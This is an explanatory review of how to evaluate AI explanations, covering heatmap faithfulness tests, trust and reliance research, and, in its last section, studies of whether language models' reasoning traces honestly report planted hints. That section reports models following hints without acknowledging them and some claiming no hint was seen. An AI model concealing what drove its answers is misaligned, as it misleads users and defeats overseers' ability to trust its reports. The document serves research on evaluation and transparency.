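# How to evaluate explanations of AI models and the trust people place in them

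## What an evaluation of explanations measures

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make AI models understandable to people. Most current models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through millions or billions of arithmetic steps, and nobody can tell the reason for an output directly from those steps. Researchers have therefore developed many ways to produce explanations. An explanation is anything given to a person or a program to account for a model's output or for how the model works.

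Not every system needs an explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the examples of postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, which people accept without explanation because errors do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. The paper argues that explanations become useful when nobody can list in advance everything the system has to get right, such as every situation in which a car might fail or every form of discrimination a lender should avoid. A person can then inspect the model's reasons and judge them. This works only if the explanation is good, and a developer cannot check an explanation against a known answer as she would a prediction. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of several hundred papers, found no agreed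 way to evaluate explanations.

Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram with the help of a model. The model classifies the scan as probably cancerous, and her screen shows a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the pixels which supposedly counted most. An evaluator can ask five things about this arrangement:

- Is the heatmap faithful? Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually drives the model's output. Some papers call it correctness or fidelity.
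- Is it plausible? Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful.
- Does the radiologist understand the model better for having seen it? The usual test is simulatability, or how well an observer can predict the model's outputs.
- Does she trust the model? Trust is her attitude that the model will serve her well in an uncertain situation.
- Does she rely on it when she should? Reliance is the observable act of following the model's advice. It is appropriate when she follows right advice and rejects wrong advice because she can tell the difference.

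Faithfulness concerns only the model and the heatmap, so an evaluator can test it without the radiologist. The other questions on the list depend on her. A good result on any one question, including faithfulness, doesn't answer the rest.

### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for its influence on the output. The radiologist's heatmap is a feature attribution drawn over an image. For a model that screens loan applications, one might be a ranked list with income at the top. Attributions are usually post-hoc, meaning a separate method computes them after training. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of the whole field, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that 70.6% had worked with feature attribution, across 16 techniques.

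Language models can explain their answers in words. A self-explanation is the model's own account of why it answered as it did, and a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text the model writes before its answer. Words are easier to follow than scores, but *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for models that process language, describes a trade-off in which more abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less closely.

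The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a scoring sheet on which a clinician adds up points. Such a model is its own explanation, though a decision tree with ten thousand branches would be too large to read in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues use the term glass-box for models whose designers specify the decision logic explicitly and keep it small enough for a person to follow. They prefer these models where feasible, but no one knows how to build a large language model this way.

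### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate plausibility and faithfulness, and they give an example of how far the two can differ. One model makes a decision, and a separate text generator, trained on justifications written by people, writes the justification. The generator learns to write plausible justifications, the sort a person would give, but nothing in its training guarantees that they are faithful to what the deciding model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case in a courtroom, because a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend will believe that she knows the basis for the prediction.

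A faithful explanation can also look wrong. If most of the cancer scans in the training data came from one machine that prints a small tag in the corner of the image, a model could learn to look for the tag. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the corner, and the radiologist would probably conclude that the heatmap was broken. Nauta and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that an odd-looking explanation may come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and that one cannot tell which by looking at the explanation.

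People who judge an explanation by looking at it can also accept a bad one. Nauta and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and co-authors in which heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines in a picture and needs no trained model. An outline of a bird seems a sensible reason for the answer "bird", so the observer accepts it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with answers that people have marked in advance, such as a box that a radiologist drew around a tumour, because a match shows only that the heatmap points where a person would look. They say that researchers should also test claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" and needs no separate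 explanation. Researchers had treated attention, the weights by which a language model combines information from different words, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on whether those weights show what drove the output.

An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will deviate from what the model did. A critic can nearly always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and set of inputs than require it to be perfect.

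How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what it will be used for. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those outputs, and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. This tool is useful to someone who only needs to decide whether to rely on a given output, and Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary in that case. The same highlights would not help an auditor who wants to know whether the model discriminates.

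### Understanding, trust and reliance

A faithful explanation can teach its reader nothing. A printout of every weight in a neural network would be accurate, but a doctor would learn nothing from it. Moshkovitz and colleagues give a less extreme example from mammography, in which a heatmap may correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist had already found but not help with risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next. People can also come to understand a model without an explanation. A radiologist who has watched the model handle several hundred scans may predict its answers fairly well.

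*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on people working with automated systems. It treats trust without full understanding as normal, because trust guides people when a system is too complex to understand completely. Lee and See care less about how much people trust a system than about whether that trust matches what the system can do, which they call calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

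Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how sharply a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a model classifies 95% of scans correctly for one type of breast tissue and 70% for another. A radiologist who trusts it almost equally on both has poor resolution, even if her trust is well calibrated on average. Trust can also be more or less specific, since a person may trust one function of a system or the whole system.

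A study that finds only that an explanation raised trust has therefore not shown that the explanation helped. If the radiologist already trusted the model too much, the explanation made the problem worse.

Trust also differs from reliance. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and workload, self-confidence and time pressure all affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note the opposite case, in which a person has to rely on a system she does not much trust.

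Relying on a model often does not mean relying on it appropriately. If the model is right 95% of the time, a radiologist who accepts everything it says will also be right 95% of the time, which looks excellent, but she will accept every one of its errors. Raees and Papangelis call this mere compliance. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Explanations can increase over-reliance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises an experiment by Bansal and co-authors with over 1,500 participants, in which people who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the AI's decision, even when it was wrong.

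### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how closely they resemble real use. Researchers still commonly use their terms, though the names are clumsy.

In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task with the explanation's help. If the explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a particular disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the evaluator measures whether they catch more errors or reach better diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a shortened version of the task, since experts have little time. They want the evaluator to compare the explanation's benefit with that of an explanation written by another person, which is a demanding baseline. This kind of study is expensive and slow because it needs scarce experts and careful design. It gives direct evidence that an explanation helps these users with this task, but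 little evidence about any other task.

In human-grounded evaluation, people without special training do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants are cheaper and easier to find, and the evaluator can control things that a hospital would not let her control, such as how long each person has to look. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three designs. In a forced choice, which measures plausibility, participants see two explanations and choose the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, an output and an explanation and say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer; in a common variant, they see the changed input and predict the new output. Such experiments can support general claims, for instance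 that people understand one format faster than another, but researchers would have to test working radiologists to learn whether a finding applies to them.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. Instead, the evaluator computes a proxy measure, a score that stands in for quality. It might be the number of rules in an explanation, or the change in the model's output after the evaluator deletes the pixels that a heatmap marks as important. These scores require little beyond computing time, so evaluators can compare thousands of variants of a method, which no human study could do. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most suitable once experiments with people have validated the type of explanation, or when a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical. The weak point is the choice of score. An explanation's length is easy to measure, for example, but evaluators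 still need evidence that shorter explanations help people.

Some researchers prefer computed scores to user studies, and not only because they cost less. Nauta and colleagues summarise their argument that people favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so a user study may penalise the method that describes the model's behaviour most accurately. This is a sound objection to using user studies to measure faithfulness, but not usefulness, which depends on users' preferences and limits. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise scores that are mathematically precise but practically meaningless, and propose that researchers treat each score as a hypothesis. Before anyone relies on a measure of stability, for example, an experiment should show that more stable explanations go with better performance on a particular task.

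Even the most expensive of the three levels of evaluation does not answer every question. If doctors diagnose better with a heatmap, the heatmap is useful, but the punctuation example explains why this does not show that it is faithful. To test faithfulness, the evaluator has to compute something from the model itself.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable, while 58% computed a score and 22% ran a user study. Only 23% of those user studies involved experts in the field of application, or about one in twenty of all the papers.

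For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large database of publications. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method on people. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed user studies that didn't use one of the phrases in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would only bring the figure to 7%. The quality of the studies is at least as worrying. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, some used only two or three experts, and many asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they thought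 the method was explainable.

In the most recent count, Moshkovitz and colleagues covered 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. They found user studies in 11% and claims to have tested faithfulness in 56%. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of 25 spot checks. The count also excludes conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The drop from 22% to 11% does not prove that practice got worse, since the two counts used different venues and different rules for including papers. For the main machine-learning conferences, a fair estimate seems to be that between one in ten and one in five papers include a user study.

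Even when people take part in an evaluation, researchers often ask for their opinions. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites an earlier review that found evaluations relied heavily on ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence. Of the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 44.1% compared explanations with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility, and 11.8% ran user studies. Nearly a quarter (23.5%) either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

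Doshi-Velez and Kim's remedy is that the evaluation should match the claim. Applied to the radiologist and her heatmap, it comes to this:

| Claim | Test it needs | Evidence that does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "This heatmap is accurate" | Change the model or the marked pixels and compute whether heatmap and output respond as they should | Radiologists think it looks right |
| "Users find it convincing" | Ask users to rate explanations or choose between them | A high faithfulness score |
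| "Users understand the model" | Have users predict its outputs, with and without the explanation | Users report that they understand |
| "Users trust it as much as they should" | Compare trust with accuracy across easy and hard cases | Average trust went up |
| "Users will catch errors" | Give the intended users both right and wrong advice, and count what they accept and reject | Users usually agree with the model |
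| "Diagnoses will improve" | Have doctors do the real task, with and without the explanation | A computed score that nobody has checked against the task |

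## Testing whether feature attributions reflect the model

A feature attribution is a claim about a model, so an evaluator can test it by changing the model and checking whether the scores change, or by changing the highest-scoring parts of the input and checking whether the output changes. It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least work, since a method that fails it is not worth testing further.

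### Scrambling the model

Everything a neural network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If they are replaced with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise anything, and a heatmap that reflected what it had learned should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several popular heatmap methods this way. They randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output layer, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original.

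The simplest method the researchers tested, the gradient, scores each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would change the output. GradCAM takes gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. The heatmaps from both methods changed when the researchers scrambled the network's weights. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap however much of the network they scrambled. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the outputs of GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation, also failed. A radiologist who used either of the methods that failed might see much the same heatmap from a model that finds tumours and from one that has learned nothing.

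The result can depend on how the evaluator measures similarity between heatmaps. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the heatmap for a picture of a bird still showed the bird's shape, and a rank correlation that ignored plus and minus signs stayed high. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost at once. The multiplication explains the difference, because it adds the outline of the image to the heatmap whatever the gradients are. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication and found that every method that didn't modify the gradients as they passed back through the network responded to the randomisation.

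Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images. A heatmap from this network should differ from one for the same image from a network trained on the true labels. If a method produces the same heatmap for a CT scan whether the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, the heatmap explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

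Both checks assume that a good heatmap would look different after the scrambling, which may not hold if the image contains a single object on a plain background. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and passed, so its earlier failure was partly due to the task. The check can rule out a method for a given task, but passing is weak evidence that the heatmap is right, since a method that always highlighted the least important pixels would also pass.

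### Deleting and restoring parts of the input

*RISE* (2018), which introduced a heatmap method of the same name, proposed two scores based on changing the input. For the deletion score, the evaluator removes pixels in order of importance, a few per cent at a time, and plots the model's probability for its original answer. If the highest-ranked pixels matter to the model, the curve falls steeply. For the insertion score, the evaluator starts from an empty image, adds the pixels back in the same order, and plots the probability again. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) summarises each curve by the area under it. A low area is better for deletion and a high one for insertion.

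For example, suppose a probability starts at 0.90 and the evaluator removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. With one heatmap, the probability falls to 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0, which gives an area under the curve of about 0.24. With another, it falls to 0.80, 0.60, 0.20 and 0, which gives an area of about 0.51, so the first heatmap has the better deletion score.

For text, researchers often use a pair of scores that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined for a benchmark of seven datasets. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer on the full text x, and let r be the words that the explanation picks out. Then:

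comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence without the words it used. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because a score near zero means the chosen words are enough to produce the answer. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the words that supposedly led to its answer.

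A hypothetical classifier gives a sentence a 0.90 probability of being positive. It gives 0.35 without the top-ranked words and 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, and both look good.

The evaluator then deletes the same number of words at random, repeats this several times, and finds that the output falls to 0.50 on average. Random deletion therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.40. Most of the explanation method's 0.55 comes from damaging the sentence at all, and only the remaining 0.15 comes from its choice of words. The evaluator should run the same control for sufficiency. If an equally large random set of words gave an output of only 0.30 on its own, its sufficiency would be 0.60, and the method's 0.10 would be much better than random selection.

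DeYoung and colleagues compared attribution methods with random scores, averaging the random results over ten orderings. On film reviews, LIME, which fits a simple model to how the output changes when words are removed, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.058 for random scores (higher is better) and a sufficiency of 0.093 against 0.330 (lower is better). The classifier's attention weights agreed better than LIME with the passages that people had marked as evidence, but their comprehensiveness was only 0.129. Choosing between the two methods by agreement with people would have favored attention, even though it did worse than LIME on both faithfulness scores.

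The number of words removed also affects the result, so DeYoung and colleagues removed the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. A fixed percentage works if every method ranks the words. Some newer tests instead blur or drop each word in proportion to its score, so a method that spreads its scores widely may destroy more of the text than one that concentrates them on a few words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that such tests can penalise methods unfairly, and adjusts for how much information each method is expected to remove from a language model's input.

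### When the altered input is the problem

All these scores depend on the assumption that the output falls because the model has lost information it was using. But a photograph full of grey holes, or a sentence with a third of its words missing, is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is unfamiliar.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a network that correctly classified 76.68% of images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and the original network did badly mainly because it had never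 seen images like these.

The replacement value also affects the test's result. An evaluator who wants to remove a lesion from a mammogram can paint it black, paint it grey or blur it. None of these is neutral. A dark patch, for example, may resemble fatty tissue and be counted by the model as evidence of health. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) varied the replacement image and found that the scores changed enough to make reliable comparison of heatmap methods difficult. An evaluator can easily detect this problem by repeating the test with a second replacement and checking whether the methods keep their order.

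### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The evaluator computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. She repeats this with different shares of pixels removed. Because the new network has learned from altered images, their unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain much of any drop in accuracy. A steeper drop therefore indicates that the heatmaps were better at finding informative pixels.

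One test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. The test used the worst possible ranking, with the twelve useless features at the top. Accuracy still fell quickly when features were removed without retraining the model, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve useless features, 75% of the total, were gone and removal of the informative ones began.

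On three large collections of photographs, the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy heatmaps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better. The original SmoothGrad, which only averages the heatmaps, did worse than a single heatmap.

The problem with retraining is that the network being tested is no longer the one the heatmaps explain. If an image contains the same information twice, the original model may have used one copy, and the retrained model can learn to use the other once the first is removed. Accuracy then stays high even though the heatmap was right. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once both copies are gone. The method also takes a lot of computation, since they trained five networks for each heatmap method at each level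 of removal.

A more serious objection is that a heatmap's shape can improve its ROAR score. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photograph in one dataset. Retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were chosen individually at random, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Neither method used any information about the model, but a network can often predict a missing pixel from its neighbours and can't do that for a missing rectangle.

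Song and colleagues exploited this by blurring existing heatmaps, which makes the removed pixels clump together. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the model. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. It also improved the score on ROAD, a later variant, in 78 of 81. They also give a mathematical counterexample with two input features, of which only the first determines the correct label. The original explanation points to whichever feature the model uses. Replacing it with one that always points to the first feature improves the ROAR score, although the new explanation contains no information about the model.

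ROAR is therefore better evidence about which pixels carry information in a dataset than about which pixels a particular model uses. An evaluator who runs it should also blur the heatmaps and check whether the ranking of methods changes.

### Planting the right answer

With synthetic data, the evaluator can decide which features matter. She might generate sensor readings in which only a bump in the middle separates class A from class B, train a model, and measure how much the heatmap overlaps with the bump. Common scores include the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, and the "pointing game", which checks whether the highest-scoring point falls inside the right region. She doesn't have to delete any features, so strange inputs and replacement values don't affect the result.

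Tests that use a planted feature rely on the weak assumption that an accurate model must be using that feature. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that high accuracy does not guarantee this. Suppose the evaluator pastes a bright square into half of a set of images. A network might detect the square, or it might respond to the higher overall brightness of those images. In the second case, a faithful heatmap would cover the whole image and score badly, while a heatmap that outlined the square would score perfectly despite misrepresenting what the model does.

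She can check for this before scoring anything by moving the square, changing its brightness while keeping the image's total brightness constant, and watching the output. She can also use the two-object images from *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Two models learn different tasks from the same images, so a heatmap method that only highlights conspicuous objects will be wrong for at least one of them. It is still unclear whether a method that works on bumps and squares will work on mammograms, where nobody knows the right answer.

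Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating the classifier too. Their experiment tested whether more accurate explanations help people, which is a separate question.

### Why the scores disagree

*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for comparing attribution methods, notes that these methods often give different scores for the same prediction. Faithfulness metrics do not settle which method is right, because they disagree too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that Tomsett and co-authors found that several popular metrics correlate only weakly, and that the method one metric ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another. The disagreement was mild on DeYoung and colleagues' film reviews, where the gradient scored better than attention on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097, where lower is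 better).

Some of the disagreement between metrics is measurement error, but not all of it. For example, a review might contain both "superb" and "wonderful", where either word is enough for the classifier to reach its answer. An explanation that names only "superb" correctly gets a perfect sufficiency score, because that word alone produces the answer, and a comprehensiveness score of zero, because "wonderful" still produces the answer when "superb" is removed.

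Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, can each reverse the order that another gives to two explanations. Infidelity, which comes from Yeh and co-authors, takes the attribution scores as numerical predictions. The evaluator subtracts a random change I from the input x and computes:

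infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here s is the model's output score, and φ·I is the drop in s that the attributions φ predict, which is the sum of each feature's attribution times the change in that feature. Lower infidelity is better. If a method doubled all its attributions, infidelity would change, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency would not, because the ranking of words would stay the same. A correlation would not change either. One such correlation is the Faithfulness Estimate, which ranges from −1 to 1. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses it to compare methods on tabular data.

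Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement unless someone specifies what the explanation is meant to show. Highlighted words may be meant to show that the answer depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Scores may be meant to predict how much the output will change, or only to rank the features. The evaluator should pick the test that matches the intended meaning, which depends on what the explanation is for.

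One example is the notice that a lender in the United States must send when it refuses credit. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, dividing the difference in score among groups of related factors, and naming the groups with the largest shares. The resulting notice describes how the applicant differs from the reference profile. Notices are also meant to help people improve their applications, and for that purpose an evaluator would want to know whether changing the named factors would get this applicant approved.

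### What the impossibility result proves

The gap between those two questions, how an input differs from a reference and what would happen if it changed, is the subject of a theorem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data or a blank image:

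sum of all scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that divides the difference from the baseline among the features by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

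Suppose, for example, that a loan model's only input is income, and that an applicant's approval score is 0.5, the same as the average over all applicants. Completeness then forces income's attribution to be zero. But if she earned slightly more, her score could rise to 0.8, fall to 0.2, or stay the same. The attribution correctly describes how her score compares with the average, but it gives no information about how a raise would change it.

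Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell whether the model's output rises or falls with income. Any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two such behaviours has a sensitivity (how reliably it detects the second behaviour) and a specificity (how reliably it recognises the first) that add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than a coin flip.

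The theorem concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, so it does not prove that SHAP fails on every real one. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested attributions on neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could be used to work out in which direction to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on the images. Researchers do make inferences that the theorem shows to be unreliable. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero, the kind of score that SHAP computes, to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

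Several things remain possible. If the model is linear, the attributions do reveal how it behaves. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. And the evaluator can always ask the model directly, by changing the feature many times and recording the outputs. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, the chance that n random queries detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ is:

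1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries find the change 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, which is a lot for one explanation but feasible for an audit.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes another limit, which applies to ranking features that carry nearly the same information, such as annual income and monthly salary. Two equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so a ranking can't be both faithful to each model and stable across them unless it leaves the order of those two features unspecified. If a heatmap changes after a model is retrained, that doesn't necessarily mean the heatmap method is at fault.

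### A defensible combination

The radiologist's hospital might worry that its model classifies images by the tag that one scanner prints in the corner, even though the heatmap highlights tissue. The evaluator should first write down the claim she wants to test, namely that the classification depends on the highlighted tissue and not on the tag.

She then scrambles the model's weights and compares the new heatmap with the original numerically, with and without signs. If the heatmap doesn't change, she should look for another method. Otherwise, she runs separate tests in which she removes the highlighted tissue or keeps only that tissue, using several sizes and at least two replacement values. She compares each result with the result for random regions of the same size and shape, because scattered random pixels would be too weak a comparison, given what Song and colleagues found about rectangles.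 If the results differ between replacement values, she reports the result for each.

A planted test fits this case well. She can train a copy of the model on scans where the tag always accompanies cancer, confirm by swapping tags that the copy uses it, and see whether the heatmap method highlights the corner. If the method misses the tag in the copy, a heatmap that doesn't highlight the tag in the original is not good evidence that the original ignores it. ROAR would add little here, because it would test newly trained networks and take a lot of computation.

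Finally, she should test the hospital's own model without a heatmap by covering or swapping the tags on several hundred scans and counting how many classifications change. If many do, the model depends on the tag, regardless of what the heatmap highlights.

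## Testing whether a language model's own explanations are faithful

A language model that screens loan applications might reject an applicant and write that her employment history is too short. Evaluators can't test that sentence as they would a heatmap, because it has no scores for ranking parts of the application and deleting them. A language model can also write fluent reasons for almost any answer. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) had a model write step-by-step explanations of the correct answers to questions it had answered wrongly.

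Ordinary training doesn't require a model's reasons to be true. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that training scores each output separately, by how well it imitates example text or how much reward it earns. Suppose a model says it rejected an applicant because of a short employment history, then approves another applicant with an even shorter one. Nothing in the training compares the second decision with the earlier explanation.

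A reasoning trace could mislead readers even though the model writes it before the answer, which may make it seem more trustworthy. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways this could happen. The answer may be fixed before the trace begins. The model may benefit from the extra computation that comes with writing more text, whatever the text is about. Or the choice of words may encode information that no reader would notice.

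### Planting a hint

If an evaluator plants a cause for the model's answer, she knows what a faithful explanation should mention. She gives the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer. Then she asks again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, she checks whether its explanation mentions the professor.

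acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted option with the hint mentioned) / (all switches to the hinted option)

Questions where the model kept its answer don't count, because the hint had no visible effect there. If the model switches 120 answers and mentions the hint in 48 of the explanations for them, the rate is 40%.

Turpin and co-authors introduced this design in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed the models' answers without appearing in the explanations. In 2025 Chen and co-authors tried six kinds of hint on two models that write long reasoning traces. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail is not evidence that a trace is faithful.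 When reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, made a model use hints more often, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which reasoning models wrote that they had seen no hint while following one.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 498 exam questions and the same six kinds of hint. One kind only moved the hinted answer to the top of the list, which leaves no text to look for, so the analysis covers the 10,276 switched answers that the other five produced. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

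These rates are much higher than the 2025 rates, but that doesn't show that newer models are more honest. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young offers three possible reasons for the increase: the new hints were more explicit, the company that hosted the model may have updated it, and the judge may have accepted more as an acknowledgement. Someone who wants to compare two models has to test both with the same hints and the same judge.

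The result also depends on which text the evaluator reads. A simple keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A short final answer leaves out most of the trace anyway, so these figures don't establish Young's conclusion that models suppress the acknowledgement. Still, a bank customer who sees only the final answer would rarely learn about the hint, whatever the trace contains.

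The test treats every switch to the hinted option as caused by the hint. But some models would change a few answers after any added sentence, and some of those changes would be to C by chance. The evaluator can estimate how many by counting switches to the wrong options that the hint didn't name. If ten answers switch to each of those options, roughly ten of the switches to C probably had nothing to do with the professor, and the evaluator shouldn't expect the explanations for those switches to mention him.

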